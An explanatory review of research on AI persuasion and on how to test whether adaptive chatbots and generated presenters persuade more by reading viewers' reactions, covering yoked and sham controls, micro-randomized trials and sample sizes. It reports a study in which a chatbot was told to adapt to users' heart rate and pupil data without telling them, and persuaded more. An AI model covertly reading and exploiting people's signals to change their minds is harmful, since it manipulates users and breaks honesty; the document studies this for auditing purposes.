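*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people in August and November 2025. The participants discussed the minimum wage or college tuition for illegal immigrants. In the November experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the share of people taking its side by 18.7 percentage points, compared with 15.6 for GPT-5, 14.7 for Gemini 3 and 11.8 for Grok 4. None of the models received a profile, so the study did not test personalization, and its figures are a baseline for strong generic persuasion.

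Telling models to rely on information, which had worked so well in the *Levers* experiments, gave mixed results here. It seemed to help Claude and Grok but cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0, and on average across models it made no clear difference. A tester can't assume that a technique, including personalization, will work equally well after the seller switches to a new model.

The conversations also gave a model little to adapt to. In November, the median participant typed 68 words in total, while the chatbot wrote 757. A camera and microphone would collect far more about Ana in the same time, though much of it would be hard to interpret.

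Long-term memory could give a chatbot a richer profile of a person than a list of demographic facts. *MERIT* (2026) describes a persuasive chatbot that combines a memory of the person with a library of lessons from earlier conversations. In 75 head-to-head comparisons with a chatbot using another memory system, the MERIT chatbot won 44 on advancing its goal and 47 on staying consistent over time. But the conversations involved written personas, and the evaluation rated the quality of the replies without measuring whether they changed a real person's mind.

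The eight-week field experiment by Velez and colleagues comes closer to a test with real users. Participants who already used AI could bring a summary of their preferences from their usual assistant, and everyone used the new assistant for four weeks before any persuasion began. Their average trust in the new assistant rose from 3.27 to 3.42 out of 5, but its quiet arguments about basic income had only a very small effect. All the groups used the same kind of familiar assistant, so the experiment can't show what memory contributed. A direct test would give every participant an assistant that argues for the same position and randomly turn off its memory of earlier conversations for half of them.

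### Video and voice compared with text

Nearly all of these experiments used text, while Ana's presenter has a voice and a face. People tend to find a political message much more believable on video than in writing, but a more believable message doesn't necessarily change more minds.

*Whale You Go Green?* (2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned 576 Americans to six groups. Four groups talked about sustainability with an AI avatar, which was a beluga whale, the activist Greta Thunberg, the actor Emma Watson or a generic human. A fifth group used a text chatbot, and the sixth had no conversation. Immediately afterwards, all four avatar groups chose more sustainable products in an on-screen task than the other two groups did.

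The four avatars did not differ significantly from one another, so a famous face was not clearly better than an anonymous one. With fewer than 100 people per group on average, the study could easily have missed a modest difference. The avatars and the chatbot also had different interfaces, and the experiment tested each only as a whole, so it can't separate the effect of seeing a face from that of hearing a voice. Participants chose products on a screen but did not buy them, and only 287 returned for the follow-up about two months later.

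The evidence on voice alone is more limited. Moore and colleagues found that GPT-5 changed beliefs more than a control conversation did, in both text and audio, but the 24 people in the audio group could also read a transcript as they talked.

Text chatbots can also persuade people more than video does. In the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, some participants watched a 30- to 60-second video of a human advocate, while others chatted with an AI about the same immigration policy. The video raised support by 13.5 points and the chatbots by 20.3 on average. The chatbots had more time and could answer questions, so this isn't a fair comparison of the two media, but it does show that a recorded advertisement is too weak a benchmark for an adaptive video. A better trial would give a video presenter and a text chatbot the same words and the same freedom to respond.

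### Why the results conflict

The studies disagree partly because they used different comparisons. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, December 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found an average difference of 0.02 standard deviations between AI and human persuaders, with an interval from about −0.05 to 0.09. This means the two were about equally persuasive, not that AI had no effect. The result provides almost no evidence about personalization, because only the study by Salvi and colleagues included it.

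Results also varied widely among the seven studies. When Hölbling and colleagues accounted for the model, the topic and the format together, conversations were more persuasive than single messages. But they estimated five differences from only 12 results, which makes it easy to find patterns that won't hold up in new data.

Studies of tailored advertising can have the same problem. Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Generated Ads*, showed 400 people ads that an AI or a human expert had written for particular personality traits. Participants chose the AI's version 51.1 percent of the time. This suggests AI can tailor an ad about as well as an expert, but it doesn't show whether tailoring helps, since both ads were tailored.

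The measured benefit of tailoring a message depends on which untailored message a study compares it with. Suppose half of viewers respond best to a pitch about saving time and half to one about children's health. Each pitch shifts opinion by 9 points among viewers it suits and by 7 among the rest. Showing everyone the same pitch therefore produces an average shift of 8 points, and matching every viewer to the right pitch raises that to 9, a gain of one point. But if researchers compare matched viewers with deliberately mismatched ones, who shift by only 7 points, they will report a gain of two.

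A real system will sometimes guess wrong. If q is the share of viewers it matches correctly, and d is the gain from perfect matching, then

gain over one pitch for everyone = (2q − 1) × d

With d at one point, a system that judges three-quarters of viewers correctly gains half a point over the generic pitch. If it is wrong more often than right, it does worse than the generic pitch. If one pitch works best for everybody, even perfect knowledge of the viewer adds nothing. The small benefit in the *Levers* experiments is consistent with this, and the paper concludes that people differ only modestly in which political arguments persuade them. They may differ more in what makes them buy something or feel guilty.

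*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) tested charity appeals in two studies. In both, people donated less after messages written for the wrong kind of person than after either generic or correctly personalized ones. Correctly personalized messages raised more money than generic ones in only one of the studies. A researcher who compared only right and wrong matches would have found a benefit from personalization in both studies.

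The measured effect of personalization also depends on the quality of the generic message. A tailored version can add little to a strong message that already covers price, convenience and health. But if the generic message is vague, a tailored one may persuade better simply because it is more specific, even among viewers who don't fit the profile.

Finally, the studies measure persuasion on scales that aren't directly comparable. Velez and colleagues reported the effect of their single open conversation as 0.36 standard deviations, as 0.49 points on a five-point scale, and as 21 percentage points when they counted only whether people supported a monthly payment. The last figure looks by far the largest because a small shift in opinion can move someone from neutral to supportive. For the same reason, the 20-point effects that Chen and colleagues reported don't show that their chatbots were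 twice as persuasive as ones that moved people 10 points on a 100-point scale.

Recent studies cited in *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), an experiment on hidden adaptation to bodily signals, found that a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality changed trust and empathy in charity conversations but did not consistently change donations. Researchers who measured only trust would have counted those results as successful persuasion.

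### Website morphing, an early closed loop

Marketing researchers built a system that adapted to live reactions long before chatbots could. *Website Morphing* (Hauser, Urban and colleagues, 2009) describes an experimental site they designed to sell broadband for BT, the British telecommunications company. The site used visitors' clicks to infer their cognitive style, or how they prefer to take in information, and changed its appearance to suit them. One version had a technical adviser, a price chart and a comparison of plans on ten features. Another had an ordinary customer who talked about the plans and compared them on only four features.

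The site inferred the style with Bayes' theorem, a rule for updating a probability as evidence arrives. Suppose half of visitors prefer pictures and half prefer text. The first group clicks on a chart 80 percent of the time, and the second group 40 percent. After one click on a chart, the probability that the visitor prefers pictures is

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.67

After a second such click, it is 0.80. By the formula for the gain from matching, this visitor's expected benefit rises from d/3 to 0.6d. Live reactions can therefore help even when a profile doesn't, if they reveal something the profile lacks. The real site distinguished 16 styles and had eight versions of its pages, so it needed more clicks. In one example, Hauser and colleagues suggest changing the page after about ten clicks.

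The site also had to learn which version sold best to each style. For each pairing of version and style, it kept two numbers, α and β, which started from survey results. A sale added one to α, and a visit without a sale added one to β. It estimated the chance of a sale as α/(α + β). If α is 3 and β is 7, the estimate is 30 percent, and one more sale raises it to 36 percent. If α is 30 and β is 70, one more sale hardly changes the estimate. The system sometimes showed a version with a lower but less certain estimate, because the extra data could increase later sales. A generated presenter that did this would be experimenting on its viewers, and some would get a pitch with a lower estimated chance of working.

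Using data from 835 survey respondents, Hauser and colleagues projected that a site that adapted to each visitor's style could increase purchase intentions by almost 20 percent, or by 21 percent if it knew each style perfectly. These increases are relative, so an intention rate of 10 percent would rise to about 12. Both figures were calculated from what people said they would buy, and no randomized trial had yet compared sales from the adaptive site with sales from a fixed one. *Morphing Banner Advertising* later reported a randomized field test of the same idea with 116,168 visitors to the technology site CNET.

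The BT site changed only once per visitor. Each visitor made one purchase decision, so if the page had changed after every click, the researchers could not have told which version led to the sale without further assumptions. They were also looking for a lasting preference, which would not change during the visit. Ana also makes a single decision, whether to subscribe, but her presenter may change its approach dozens of times before she decides, while her mood changes too.

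## Isolating the effect of adaptation

A tester can check whether the changes Ana's presenter makes help sell the plan by randomly assigning viewers to different versions of the pitch and comparing versions that differ as little as possible.

### Six versions of the pitch

A full trial would have six groups, or arms.

| Arm | What the viewer gets | Compare with | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|---|
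| No message | An unrelated video | – | – |
| Best static message | The fixed pitch that did best in a pilot | No message | The effect of a good pitch |
| Static tailoring | A fixed pitch written for the viewer's profile | Best static message | The benefit of knowing the profile |
| Interaction without personal data | A presenter that answers questions but has no profile and no sensors | Best static message | The benefit of conversation, including any extra time and facts |
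| Yoked control | A pitch that the system generated for another viewer with a similar profile | Static tailoring | The effect of longer or more varied material that doesn't respond to this viewer |
| Full adaptation | A pitch that the system generates from the viewer's own profile and reactions | Yoked control | The adaptation effect |

Subtracting each row from the next would sometimes mislead, because some adjacent rows differ in more than one way. The interactive presenter has no profile, so comparing it with the tailored pitch would mix the gain from conversation with the loss of the profile. The yoked pitch draws on a profile but can't answer questions, so comparing it with the interactive presenter would mix the gain from the profile with the loss of conversation.

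Studies differ on how much conversation adds. In the *Levers* experiments, conversation beat a 200-word message by about three points. *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent* (2025), a trial with 879 people, found no clear advantage. In that trial, a chatbot modeled on motivational interviewing raised people's intention to take a stool test by 12.9 points over no message, and a single AI-written message raised it by 11.9 (95 percent interval for the difference, −3.4 to 5.5). For colonoscopy, the chatbot did slightly worse than the single message, but that difference could also be due to chance.

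*Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (2025) also found static and conversational AI about equally persuasive, although conversation left people more certain of their positions, whether or not they had changed them. When Hölbling and colleagues compared the two formats without adjusting for model or topic, single messages did 0.05 standard deviations worse than conversations (interval −0.20 to 0.10).

None of these comparisons isolates adaptation, because a conversation usually also gives people more information. A tester can reduce this difference by giving the static and interactive versions the same running time and the same list of facts.

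### Replaying someone else's pitch

Suppose the system generates a pitch for another viewer, Ben, and changes it as his face changes. It then plays the recording to Ana, who is Ben's yoked control. She sees the same words, images and changes for the same length of time, but none of the changes responds to her. If every recording goes to one other viewer, the two groups watch exactly the same set of pitches, so differences in content cancel out. The calculation is then simple:

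adaptation effect = mean outcome under full adaptation − mean outcome under the yoked control

Ben and Ana need similar profiles. If Ben is a student without children, and Ana gets his pitch about cheap dinners for one, the result will include both the effect of static tailoring and the effect of responding to her reactions.

In *Empirical Analysis of EEG and ERPs for Psychophysiological Adaptive Task Allocation* (2001), Prinzel, Pope and colleagues used yoking to test a NASA system that read brain signals. Thirty-six people performed a tracking task that switched between manual and automatic control. In one group, each person's own brain activity triggered the switches. A second group got the same sequences of switches as the first, and a third got random sequences. The adaptive group made smaller tracking errors and reported a lower workload than either of the others. Earlier studies of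 the system hadn't ruled out that the benefit came from the extra switching.

The closest precedent for persuasion is *Digital chameleons* (2005), an experiment by Bailenson and Yee. A character in virtual reality presented an argument while either copying the listener's head movements four seconds later or replaying another participant's recorded movements. The characters that copied the listener were more persuasive. The replay worked as a control because the character's speech didn't depend on what the listener did.

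Later results are less clear. *Creating Rapport with Virtual Agents* (Gratch, Wang and colleagues, 2007) cites another mirroring experiment that found no significant difference on several outcomes. In the paper's own experiment, people retold a story to a virtual listener that either nodded and shifted in response to them or replayed its responses to an earlier speaker. The 24 people in each group reported similar rapport, averaging 5.04 with the responsive listener and 4.79 with the replay on a scale from 0 to 8. In a subsample of 12 pairs, people facing the replay used about twice as many fillers such as "um", which the paper treats as evidence that timing matters. But the averages for the full groups were 14.0 with the replay and 13.1 with the responsive listener, so the subsample may have exaggerated the difference.

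A yoked pitch can also persuade less than a good static one, because badly timed changes are distracting. If the best static message moves people 8 points, the yoked control 6 and full adaptation 8, the adaptation effect is 2 points, but the seller gains nothing by using adaptation instead of the static message. Researchers would miss this if they left the static message out of the trial.

### When the viewer can talk back

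Yoking works for a video that responds only to passive signals, but not for a conversation. If Ana asks how to cancel, and the replayed presenter explains which recipes contain nuts because Ben asked about that, she will probably conclude that the app is broken. Sales in the yoked arm would fall, and the adaptation effect would look much larger than it is.

The alternative is to keep the viewer's words and replace the passive signals. The system receives what Ana says, so its answers make sense, but the gaze, expression and pulse readings it receives are someone else's. In the comparison arm, it receives her real readings. The system answers her questions in both arms, so the difference between them is the effect of adapting to passive signals.

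Both arms also need the same instructions. In *Sensed but Not Told*, a chatbot argued with people in virtual reality headsets, with or without data on their heart rate and pupils. The arm without sensing lacked both the data and the instruction to infer the person's state and adapt to it. The instruction had made a difference in a preliminary test, where judges looked for emotional adaptation in the chatbot's replies. They found it in 251 of 252 judgments when the chatbot had both the data and the instruction, 38 when it had only the instruction, 7 when it had only the data, and 18 when it had neither. A third arm, with the instruction and a sham signal, would have shown whether people's real data had more effect than any plausible numbers.

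A single network that takes in raw sound and video is harder to test. If the tester substitutes footage of another viewer, the presenter may compliment Ana on a mug she isn't holding. Footage of Ana from two minutes earlier avoids this problem, but it may still show that she is tired or generally anxious, so using it removes only the network's access to her current reactions.

To study adaptation to the words themselves, the tester could yoke the tactics instead of the sentences. If the presenter switched from price to children's health after Ben's third reply, it would make the same switch after Ana's third reply, whatever she had said, while still answering her questions. If the system writes several candidate replies and picks the one with the highest predicted effect, the control could pick at random from the same candidates. Every candidate would make sense to Ana, but her reactions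 would no longer affect the final choice.

### Sham signals in brain research

Neurofeedback researchers have worked on this problem for years. In neurofeedback, people watch a live display of their own brain activity and try to change it, sometimes as a treatment for anxiety or depression. They may improve because the feedback works, or because they are lying in an impressive scanner and expect to get better. *Control Freaks* (Sorger, Scharnowski and colleagues, 2019) reviews the controls researchers use to tell these explanations apart. One of the most common is sham feedback, which is either artificial or a recording from another participant.

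The main risk is that people notice that the display doesn't respond to them, get frustrated and stop trying. This happened in some of the studies Sorger and colleagues reviewed but not in many others, and a number didn't test for it. People are more likely to notice when the display updates every few seconds than when it gives a summary at the end. The risk is smaller for Ana, because she isn't trying to control anything and has no reason to look for a connection between her pulse and the presenter's next line.

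Replayed feedback has to be recorded first, so the real-feedback group normally goes first and the staff know who is in which group. *Neurofeedback-Linked Suppression of Cortical β Bursts Speeds Up Movement Initiation* avoided this by replaying recordings from people outside the study. In *Closed-Loop Frontal Midlineθ Neurofeedback*, the researchers paired the 24 participants by age and gender. They randomly gave one member of each pair real feedback and showed the other a replay of it, without telling the technician which was which.

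*Activity or connectivity?*, a study of people with Huntington's disease, afterwards compared the control participants' real brain signals with the signals they had been shown and found very little correlation. A tester should make the same comparison between Ana's gaze and Ben's. If most viewers look away when they hear the price, Ben's gaze will provide much of the same information as Ana's, and the measured effect of adaptation will be small. That result would be correct, because the system doesn't need a camera to detect a reaction it can already predict.

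Neurofeedback researchers also train some people to raise a brain signal and others to lower it. A placebo might make both groups feel better, but it can't easily explain changes in opposite directions. The equivalent here would be a second presenter that uses Ana's reactions to make her less interested in the plan. If both presenters succeeded, the reactions must have contained usable information. But the gap between the two presenters' results would be larger than the adaptation effect, so the tester shouldn't report that gap as the effect.

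### How many viewers the trial needs

In a hypothetical trial, viewers rate from 0 to 100 how much they want the meal plan. Compared with no message, the static message raises ratings by 5.0 points, the yoked control by 7.5 and full adaptation by 9.0. The effect of adaptation is 9.0 − 7.5 = 1.5 points. Comparing full adaptation only with the static message would give 4.0 points, but 2.5 of those come from other differences, such as longer or more varied material.

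The number of people needed in each arm is

n = 2σ²(z₁ + z₂)² / δ²

where σ is the standard deviation of the ratings and δ is the difference the tester wants to detect. For a two-sided test at the 5 percent level, z₁ is 1.96. For 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference if it exists, z₂ is 0.84. With a standard deviation of 25 points,

n = 2 × 25² × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 1.5² ≈ 4,360

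A trial would need only about 610 people per arm to detect the 4-point difference from the static message, so researchers may be tempted to settle for this less informative comparison. A trial of that size would have about an 18 percent chance of detecting the adaptation effect.

Because δ is squared, an effect half as large needs four times as many people. If adaptation added only half a point, as personalization did in the largest experiments, the trial would need about 39,000 people per arm, and comparing subgroups of viewers would require even more. Also asking for the same rating before the pitch reduces the number needed. If the two ratings have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the earlier one multiplies the required number by 1 − 0.7², which lowers it from 4,360 to about 2,220.

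### Randomizing each rewrite

A tester can also learn more from each viewer by running a micro-randomized trial. At each opportunity to intervene, the computer randomly decides whether to do so, so the same person contributes to both sides of the comparison many times. Health researchers developed the method for phone apps that send prompts during the day.

Qian, Walton and colleagues (2021), in *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions*, illustrate this design with HeartSteps, an app that encourages inactive people to move. At 210 decision points per person, five a day for six weeks, the app randomly decided whether to send each of 37 people a suggestion, with a 60 percent chance of doing so. It sent nothing at unsuitable moments, such as when the person seemed to be driving. A wristband counted their steps over the next 30 minutes. A suggestion increased steps by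 about 14 percent on average, with an interval from −1 to 31 percent. The estimated effect was 66 percent on the first day but 16 percent halfway through, perhaps because people got used to the messages.

For Ana's presenter, the opportunities are the moments when the system would normally change its next line. Each time, the computer decides at random whether to let it. The quantity to estimate is

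E[Y(t+1) under rewrite − Y(t+1) under no rewrite | history up to t]

E means the average, and Y(t+1) is the outcome just after opportunity t, for example the belief rating that Moore and colleagues collected after each turn of four-turn conversations. The history is everything that happened before the decision, including Ana's reactions and any earlier rewrites. Nobody can observe both outcomes for Ana at the same moment, but randomization lets the tester compare averages over many similar moments. The tester usually averages over most of the history and keeps one or two features of interest, such as whether the viewer had just looked away.

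A rewritten line might do better because it would work better on any viewer. The computer should therefore choose among three options: keep the planned line, rewrite it using Ana's signal, or rewrite it using a sham signal. The difference in results between the two kinds of rewrite is the adaptation effect for that step. Statisticians have extended the method to more than two options, and *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (2026) applies that version to an AI training tool.

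Ana's rating before a rewrite may result from an earlier rewrite, and standard models for repeated measurements can then give wrong answers even in large samples. Qian and colleagues recommend weighted and centered least squares, which still works if the tester misjudges what drives people's ratings in general, as long as the model of the rewrite's effect is right.

The effects of the individual steps don't necessarily add up to the effect of the whole pitch, because earlier rewrites can change the effects of later ones. Suppose a pitch has two opportunities for a rewrite. Either rewrite alone raises Ana's rating by 3 points, but both together raise it by only 4, because they address the same worry. In a trial that rewrites half the time, the first rewrite has an effect of 3 points. The second adds 3 points for viewers who didn't get the first and 1 point for those who did, an average of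 2. The sum is 5 points, but the true total is 4. Steps can also reinforce one another, for instance if an early rewrite earns Ana's trust, and the sum would then be too low.

The estimate for a step also depends on how often the system rewrites during the trial. If the system in this example rewrote the first line 90 percent of the time, the average effect of the second rewrite would fall to 1.2 points. *Micro-randomized Trials with Categorical Treatments and Binary Proximal Outcome* (2026) points out that developers can use this dependence to decide whether to intervene more or less often than in the trial. For an auditor, it means that a result from a trial with few rewrites may not apply to a product with many.

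Measuring the outcome later doesn't remove the problem, because an effect over a longer window depends on what happens at the opportunities to intervene in between, as *Doubly Robust Estimation of Causal Excursion Effects in Micro-Randomized Trials* (2024) explains. The tester could let later rewrites follow the trial's random schedule or assume there were none, and these choices can give different results. An immediate gain may also disappear by the end of the window, just as someone who walks after a prompt may walk less that evening.

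Micro-randomization is best for finding out when adapting helps and which signals matter. To measure the total effect of a finished system, the tester should assign each viewer to one version at the start and keep them on it.

### Faults that can look like adaptation

Differences in length and content are the easiest to check because they show up in the session logs. In *Sensed but Not Told*, conversations with sensing on were 0.77 turns shorter on average, and about 68 percent of the chatbot's replies contained a question mark, compared with 92 percent when sensing was off. A more assertive chatbot might have persuaded people regardless of their heart rates. Yoking equalizes the material only if the sessions last equally long. Gratch and colleagues had to restart the recording when a speaker outlasted it. If an adaptive pitch lasts longer because it holds people's interest, the extra time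 is part of its effect, so the tester shouldn't simply adjust for it. A second comparison with a fixed running time would show how much of the effect remains without it.

Uneven dropout can make adaptation appear to have an effect when it has none. Suppose each arm has 1,000 people, of whom 900 would move 8 points and 100 wouldn't move at all, for an average of 7.2. If adaptation does nothing except annoy those 100 into leaving, the average among those who remain in that arm is 8.0. The first sign is a difference between arms in how many people finish, or in the starting opinions of those who leave. The colorectal screening trial reported on groups of 206 to 241 people. If it assigned equal numbers to each group, chance could easily produce that spread. The tester should try to get a final rating from everyone, including those who left early. In a micro-randomized trial, the same problem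 arises when viewers skip a rating after a rewrite they disliked.

Comparing adaptive media with a weak static message can make adaptation look more effective than it is. In the screening trial, the single AI message raised people's intention to take a stool test by 4.8 points more than patient material written by experts. If the researchers had compared the chatbot only with the expert material, they might have credited conversation with a gain that a static message could also achieve. Neurofeedback research shows a similar pattern. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of neurofeedback training efficacy and neural mechanisms*, which covers treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder, notes that the three studies with the largest effects all had passive control groups. A static message that barely beats no message may be too weak for a fair comparison. The tester should try several static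 messages in a pilot and then measure the best one again in the main trial, since part of its lead in the pilot may have been luck.

Model updates matter most when the arms run at different times, for example when the tester collects all the adaptive sessions first and replays them later. In the *Levers* experiments, two versions of GPT-4o released seven months apart differed by 3.5 points, more than twice the adaptation effect in the invented trial. An update is a likely cause if results change suddenly on the same date in all the arms that generate new material. The tester should use the same model version throughout, stop the system from learning between viewers, and run the arms at the same time.

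Finally, viewers may guess which version they are watching. Sorger and colleagues recommend asking people afterwards whether they think they got the real treatment, and how confident they are. If 70 percent of the adaptive arm and 40 percent of the yoked arm think the presenter was responding to them, expectation could explain some of the difference in outcomes. The guesses aren't conclusive, because people may assume the presenter was adapting to them if they found the pitch convincing. Telling viewers in advance that some will get a sham signal encourages them to look for mismatches. Some clinical trials mention only that there are two conditions and explain the difference at the end.

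The tester can also directly measure the effect of believing that the system is responding to the viewer. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022), participants solved 40 word puzzles with no adaptation and 40 with what a cover story described as adaptation to their physiology. They also solved five extra puzzles that supposedly calibrated the system. In a trial of Ana's presenter, the tester could tell a random half of the viewers in each arm that the presenter is reading their reactions. *Sensed but Not Told* included one conversation in which people believed the chatbot was sensing them when it wasn't, but this always came in the second half of the session, when they may also have been tired or bored. Choosing at random which viewers are told avoids that problem and shows whether a real signal has any further effect on viewers who already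 think they are being watched.

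## Testing systems that read the viewer's body

Ana's presenter uses her gaze, face and voice, but a headset or watch could also give it her heart rate. *Sensed but Not Told*, the November 2026 experiment on hidden adaptation, tested whether a chatbot persuades people more when it receives such signals without their knowledge.

### A chatbot with hidden access to heart rate and pupils

The researchers recruited 24 people aged 18 to 40 through a university. Each held four spoken conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023, while wearing a virtual reality headset. Beforehand, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with 20 statements on subjects such as education and social media, and chose four on which they had a clear position. In each conversation, the chatbot argued against one of these positions for six to eight minutes, speaking at most two sentences at a time. It had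 a voice but no face. Afterwards, participants rated their agreement with the statement again and how persuasive the chatbot had been, also from 1 to 7.

Sensors in the headset measured heart rate once a second and pupil diameter 120 times a second. In two of the four conversations, the model received a summary of these readings for each turn, with instructions to infer the person's state, choose a tone and adapt without mentioning the signals. In the other two, it received neither. The headset looked and felt the same throughout.

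The summary gave only the standard deviations of heart rate and pupil size during the turn, plus the person's resting averages. A standard deviation shows how much a reading varied but not in which direction. A heart rate that climbs steadily from 70 to 80 beats per minute has the same standard deviation as one that falls steadily from 80 to 70, so the model couldn't distinguish someone getting agitated from someone calming down.

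Participants had two conversations with the chatbot, one with sensing and one without, before anyone told them that it could receive their signals. The experimenter then said that the chatbot would now read their heart rate and pupil size, and they had two more conversations, again one with sensing and one without. The order within each pair varied between participants.

Before this announcement, participants rated the chatbot's persuasiveness 3.75 on average with sensing and 2.33 without it, a difference of 1.42 points (95 percent interval, 0.66 to 2.17). Adjusting for which version people used first reduced the difference slightly, to 1.34.

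Attitudes also moved an extra 0.57 points toward the chatbot's position with sensing (interval 0.06 to 1.07). This estimate combines conversations from before and after the announcement, so it doesn't isolate the effect of hidden sensing. The researchers left out three conversations in which the participant had started at the neutral midpoint. The table shows the results for the other 93.

| Attitude after the conversation | Sensing on | Sensing off |
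|---|---|---|
| Closer to the chatbot's position | 25 | 12 |
| Unchanged | 16 | 28 |
| Further from it | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 47 | 46 |

People moved toward the chatbot in 53 percent of conversations with sensing and 26 percent of those without, an odds ratio of 3.20 (1.50 to 6.80).

These effects are surprisingly large. A seven-point scale has six steps, so 0.57 points is roughly 9.5 points on a 100-point scale, with an interval from about 1 to 18. Personalization added about half a point on a 100-point scale in the *Levers* experiments. Small studies that find a significant effect tend to overestimate it, so the true effect may well be near the bottom of the interval. Participants also discussed a different topic in each conversation, so the topics could explain some of the difference, although adjusting for the strength of participants' initial attitudes and the order of the conversations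 changed the results little.

The persuasiveness ratings are harder to interpret than the attitudes. For example, one participant said the chatbot's points were valid but hadn't changed their very strong opinion.

### The announcement halfway through

After the announcement, sensing's advantage in the ratings shrank to 0.33 points, with an interval from −0.11 to 0.78. Ratings fell for both versions, to averages of about 2.2 with sensing and 1.9 without. The version without sensing had no access to people's signals, but they now had reason to think it was reading them.

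The attitude results don't show that disclosure protects people. Participants' attitudes moved toward the chatbot's position about as much in the second half as in the first. The researchers also found no clear change in the effect of sensing on attitudes, though with only 24 participants they could easily have missed one. Participants may have become more critical of the chatbot without becoming harder to persuade.

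Fatigue or boredom could also have lowered the later ratings. The ratings for the four conversations, averaged over the two versions, were 2.84, 3.24, 1.96 and 2.12, in order. The announcement would explain the sudden drop after the second conversation better than gradual fatigue would, but other explanations remain possible.

The announcement was also limited to the conversations still to come, and participants learned about the earlier sensing only in a final debriefing. It didn't show them which replies the readings had influenced. One participant knew about the signals but "couldn't really tell what it was doing" with them. The experiment didn't test a notice beside each adapted reply, which might have a different effect.

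### Did the readings matter?

Turning sensing off removed both the readings and the instruction to adapt, so either could have made the chatbot more persuasive. In the preliminary test, the model seldom adapted visibly unless it had both, presumably because the instruction prompts it to use the readings and the readings give it something to adapt to. But the judges in that test assessed whether a reply adapted to an emotion and didn't check whether the person had that emotion.

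A language model that is required to infer an emotion from a few numbers will probably infer one whatever the numbers are. If it received a stranger's pupil readings instead of Ana's, it might still conclude that Ana is defensive and ask her fewer questions, as the chatbot did when sensing was on.

Suppose a new trial adds an arm with the same instruction but a sham signal, which uses another person's readings. If the average persuasiveness rating were 3.7 with real readings, 3.6 with sham readings and 2.3 with neither, nearly all of the advantage would come from the change in style. If the sham readings scored only 2.4, the viewer's own readings would contain useful information.

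Such a trial need not be large. The differences between each person's two ratings before the announcement had a standard deviation of about 1.8 points. When everyone tries both versions, the number of people needed is

n = σ²(z₁ + z₂)² / δ²

where σ is now that standard deviation. For 80 percent power, about 50 people would be enough to detect a gap between real and sham readings half as large as the original 1.42 points. Detecting a gap one-fifth as large would take about 310. The sham readings should come from a similar point in another conversation, on a scale that matches the person's own resting averages, so that the numbers look plausible to the model.

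The trial should also use a current model. A newer model might extract more from the readings, or it might learn so much from people's words that the readings add little. Adaptive video could also widen or narrow the gap between real and sham signals. GPT-4 Turbo received one summary per turn, while Wan-Streamer processes the viewer's face and voice continuously.

### Films and images that follow brain signals

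Brain signals can also control pictures directly. *Introducing ReTiNA-Cinema* (Bellemare-Pepin, Thölke and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that restyles a film according to the viewer's electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity from electrodes on the scalp.

The system keeps the latest two seconds of signal from each electrode. It converts each sample to 1 if it is above the average for that window and 0 if it is below, then calculates the Lempel-Ziv complexity of the resulting sequence, a measure of how varied it is. Irregular sequences score higher than repetitive ones such as 01010101. The system averages the scores across the scalp and compares the result with the viewer's running average.

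A score above that average selects one text prompt, such as "abstract painting, pastel textures", and a score below it selects another. An image model redraws each frame to match the prompt, at about 15 frames a second. The effect gets stronger the further the score is from the average. If the score is exactly average, the original frame appears. The plot, dialogue and order of scenes stay the same. In another mode, a second AI model receives a still from the film every 30 seconds and generates new prompts to suit it.

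A change in the EEG can begin to affect the picture within 100 to 150 milliseconds. But the system computes its score from a two-second window, so half a second after a sudden change in the viewer's brain activity, the new activity fills only a quarter of the window. The system recalculates the score 30 times a second, but successive windows share 98.3 percent of their samples. Anyone testing a system like this should report the window length as well as the delay, because the delay alone makes the system look more responsive than it is.

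Comparing viewers with their own average also guarantees that the film will switch styles, even if nothing meaningful happens in the viewer's mind, because random variation puts some scores above the average and others below it. Higher complexity is linked to alert wakefulness and psychedelic states, but Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues don't treat it as a measure of emotion or engagement.

They did not test whether the altered pictures affected viewers. Their demonstrations used EEG recorded earlier, so the pictures couldn't influence the signals that controlled them. They call for trials that compare real EEG with sham EEG.

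Other researchers start from a target brain response and search for images that produce it. Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *MindPilot*, describe a system that repeats four steps:

- show some images and obtain the EEG response to each
- score how closely each response matches the target
- make the best images, and others like them, more likely to appear in the next round
- generate new images by blending features of successful ones

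Most of the results come from simulations in which a neural network predicted the EEG response to each image. The best network's predictions had an average correlation of 0.34 with real recordings, compared with an estimated maximum of about 0.39 given the noise in the data. Similarity to the target, where 1 is a perfect match, rose from 0.60 for random images to 0.85 at the best step. The search can therefore work in simulation, but a real brain may respond differently.

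Ten people then took part in two experiments. In the first, they memorized a picture and looked at a series of others while their EEG guided which image came next. Their ratings of the images' similarity to the memorized one increased over ten rounds. Li and colleagues also reported a correlation between the EEG scores and these ratings, but they excluded four participants from that analysis because of poor recordings. The study materials don't give a numerical cutoff for exclusion.

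The second experiment tried to make people feel better. Participants looked at each image for two seconds and rated their feelings from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive), and the system used these ratings, not EEG, to choose more images. The average rating rose from 0.45 to 0.60 over ten rounds. This closed loop changed how people said they felt, but it may have done so by learning something true of nearly everyone, such as that puppies are more pleasant than car crashes. A yoked control, in which one participant sees the images the system chose for another, could test this.

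*NeuroVolve* (Chen, Jamison and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that generates images designed to produce chosen responses in particular brain regions. The system alters an image's numerical representation until a model predicts the desired response, then generates the corresponding picture. The predictions are based on functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. In simulations based on eight people's scans, images that targeted a face-sensitive region filled with faces. The system could also target combinations, such as a strong response in one region and a weak one in another. The images it produced for different people reflected some of the differences in what their brains responded to.

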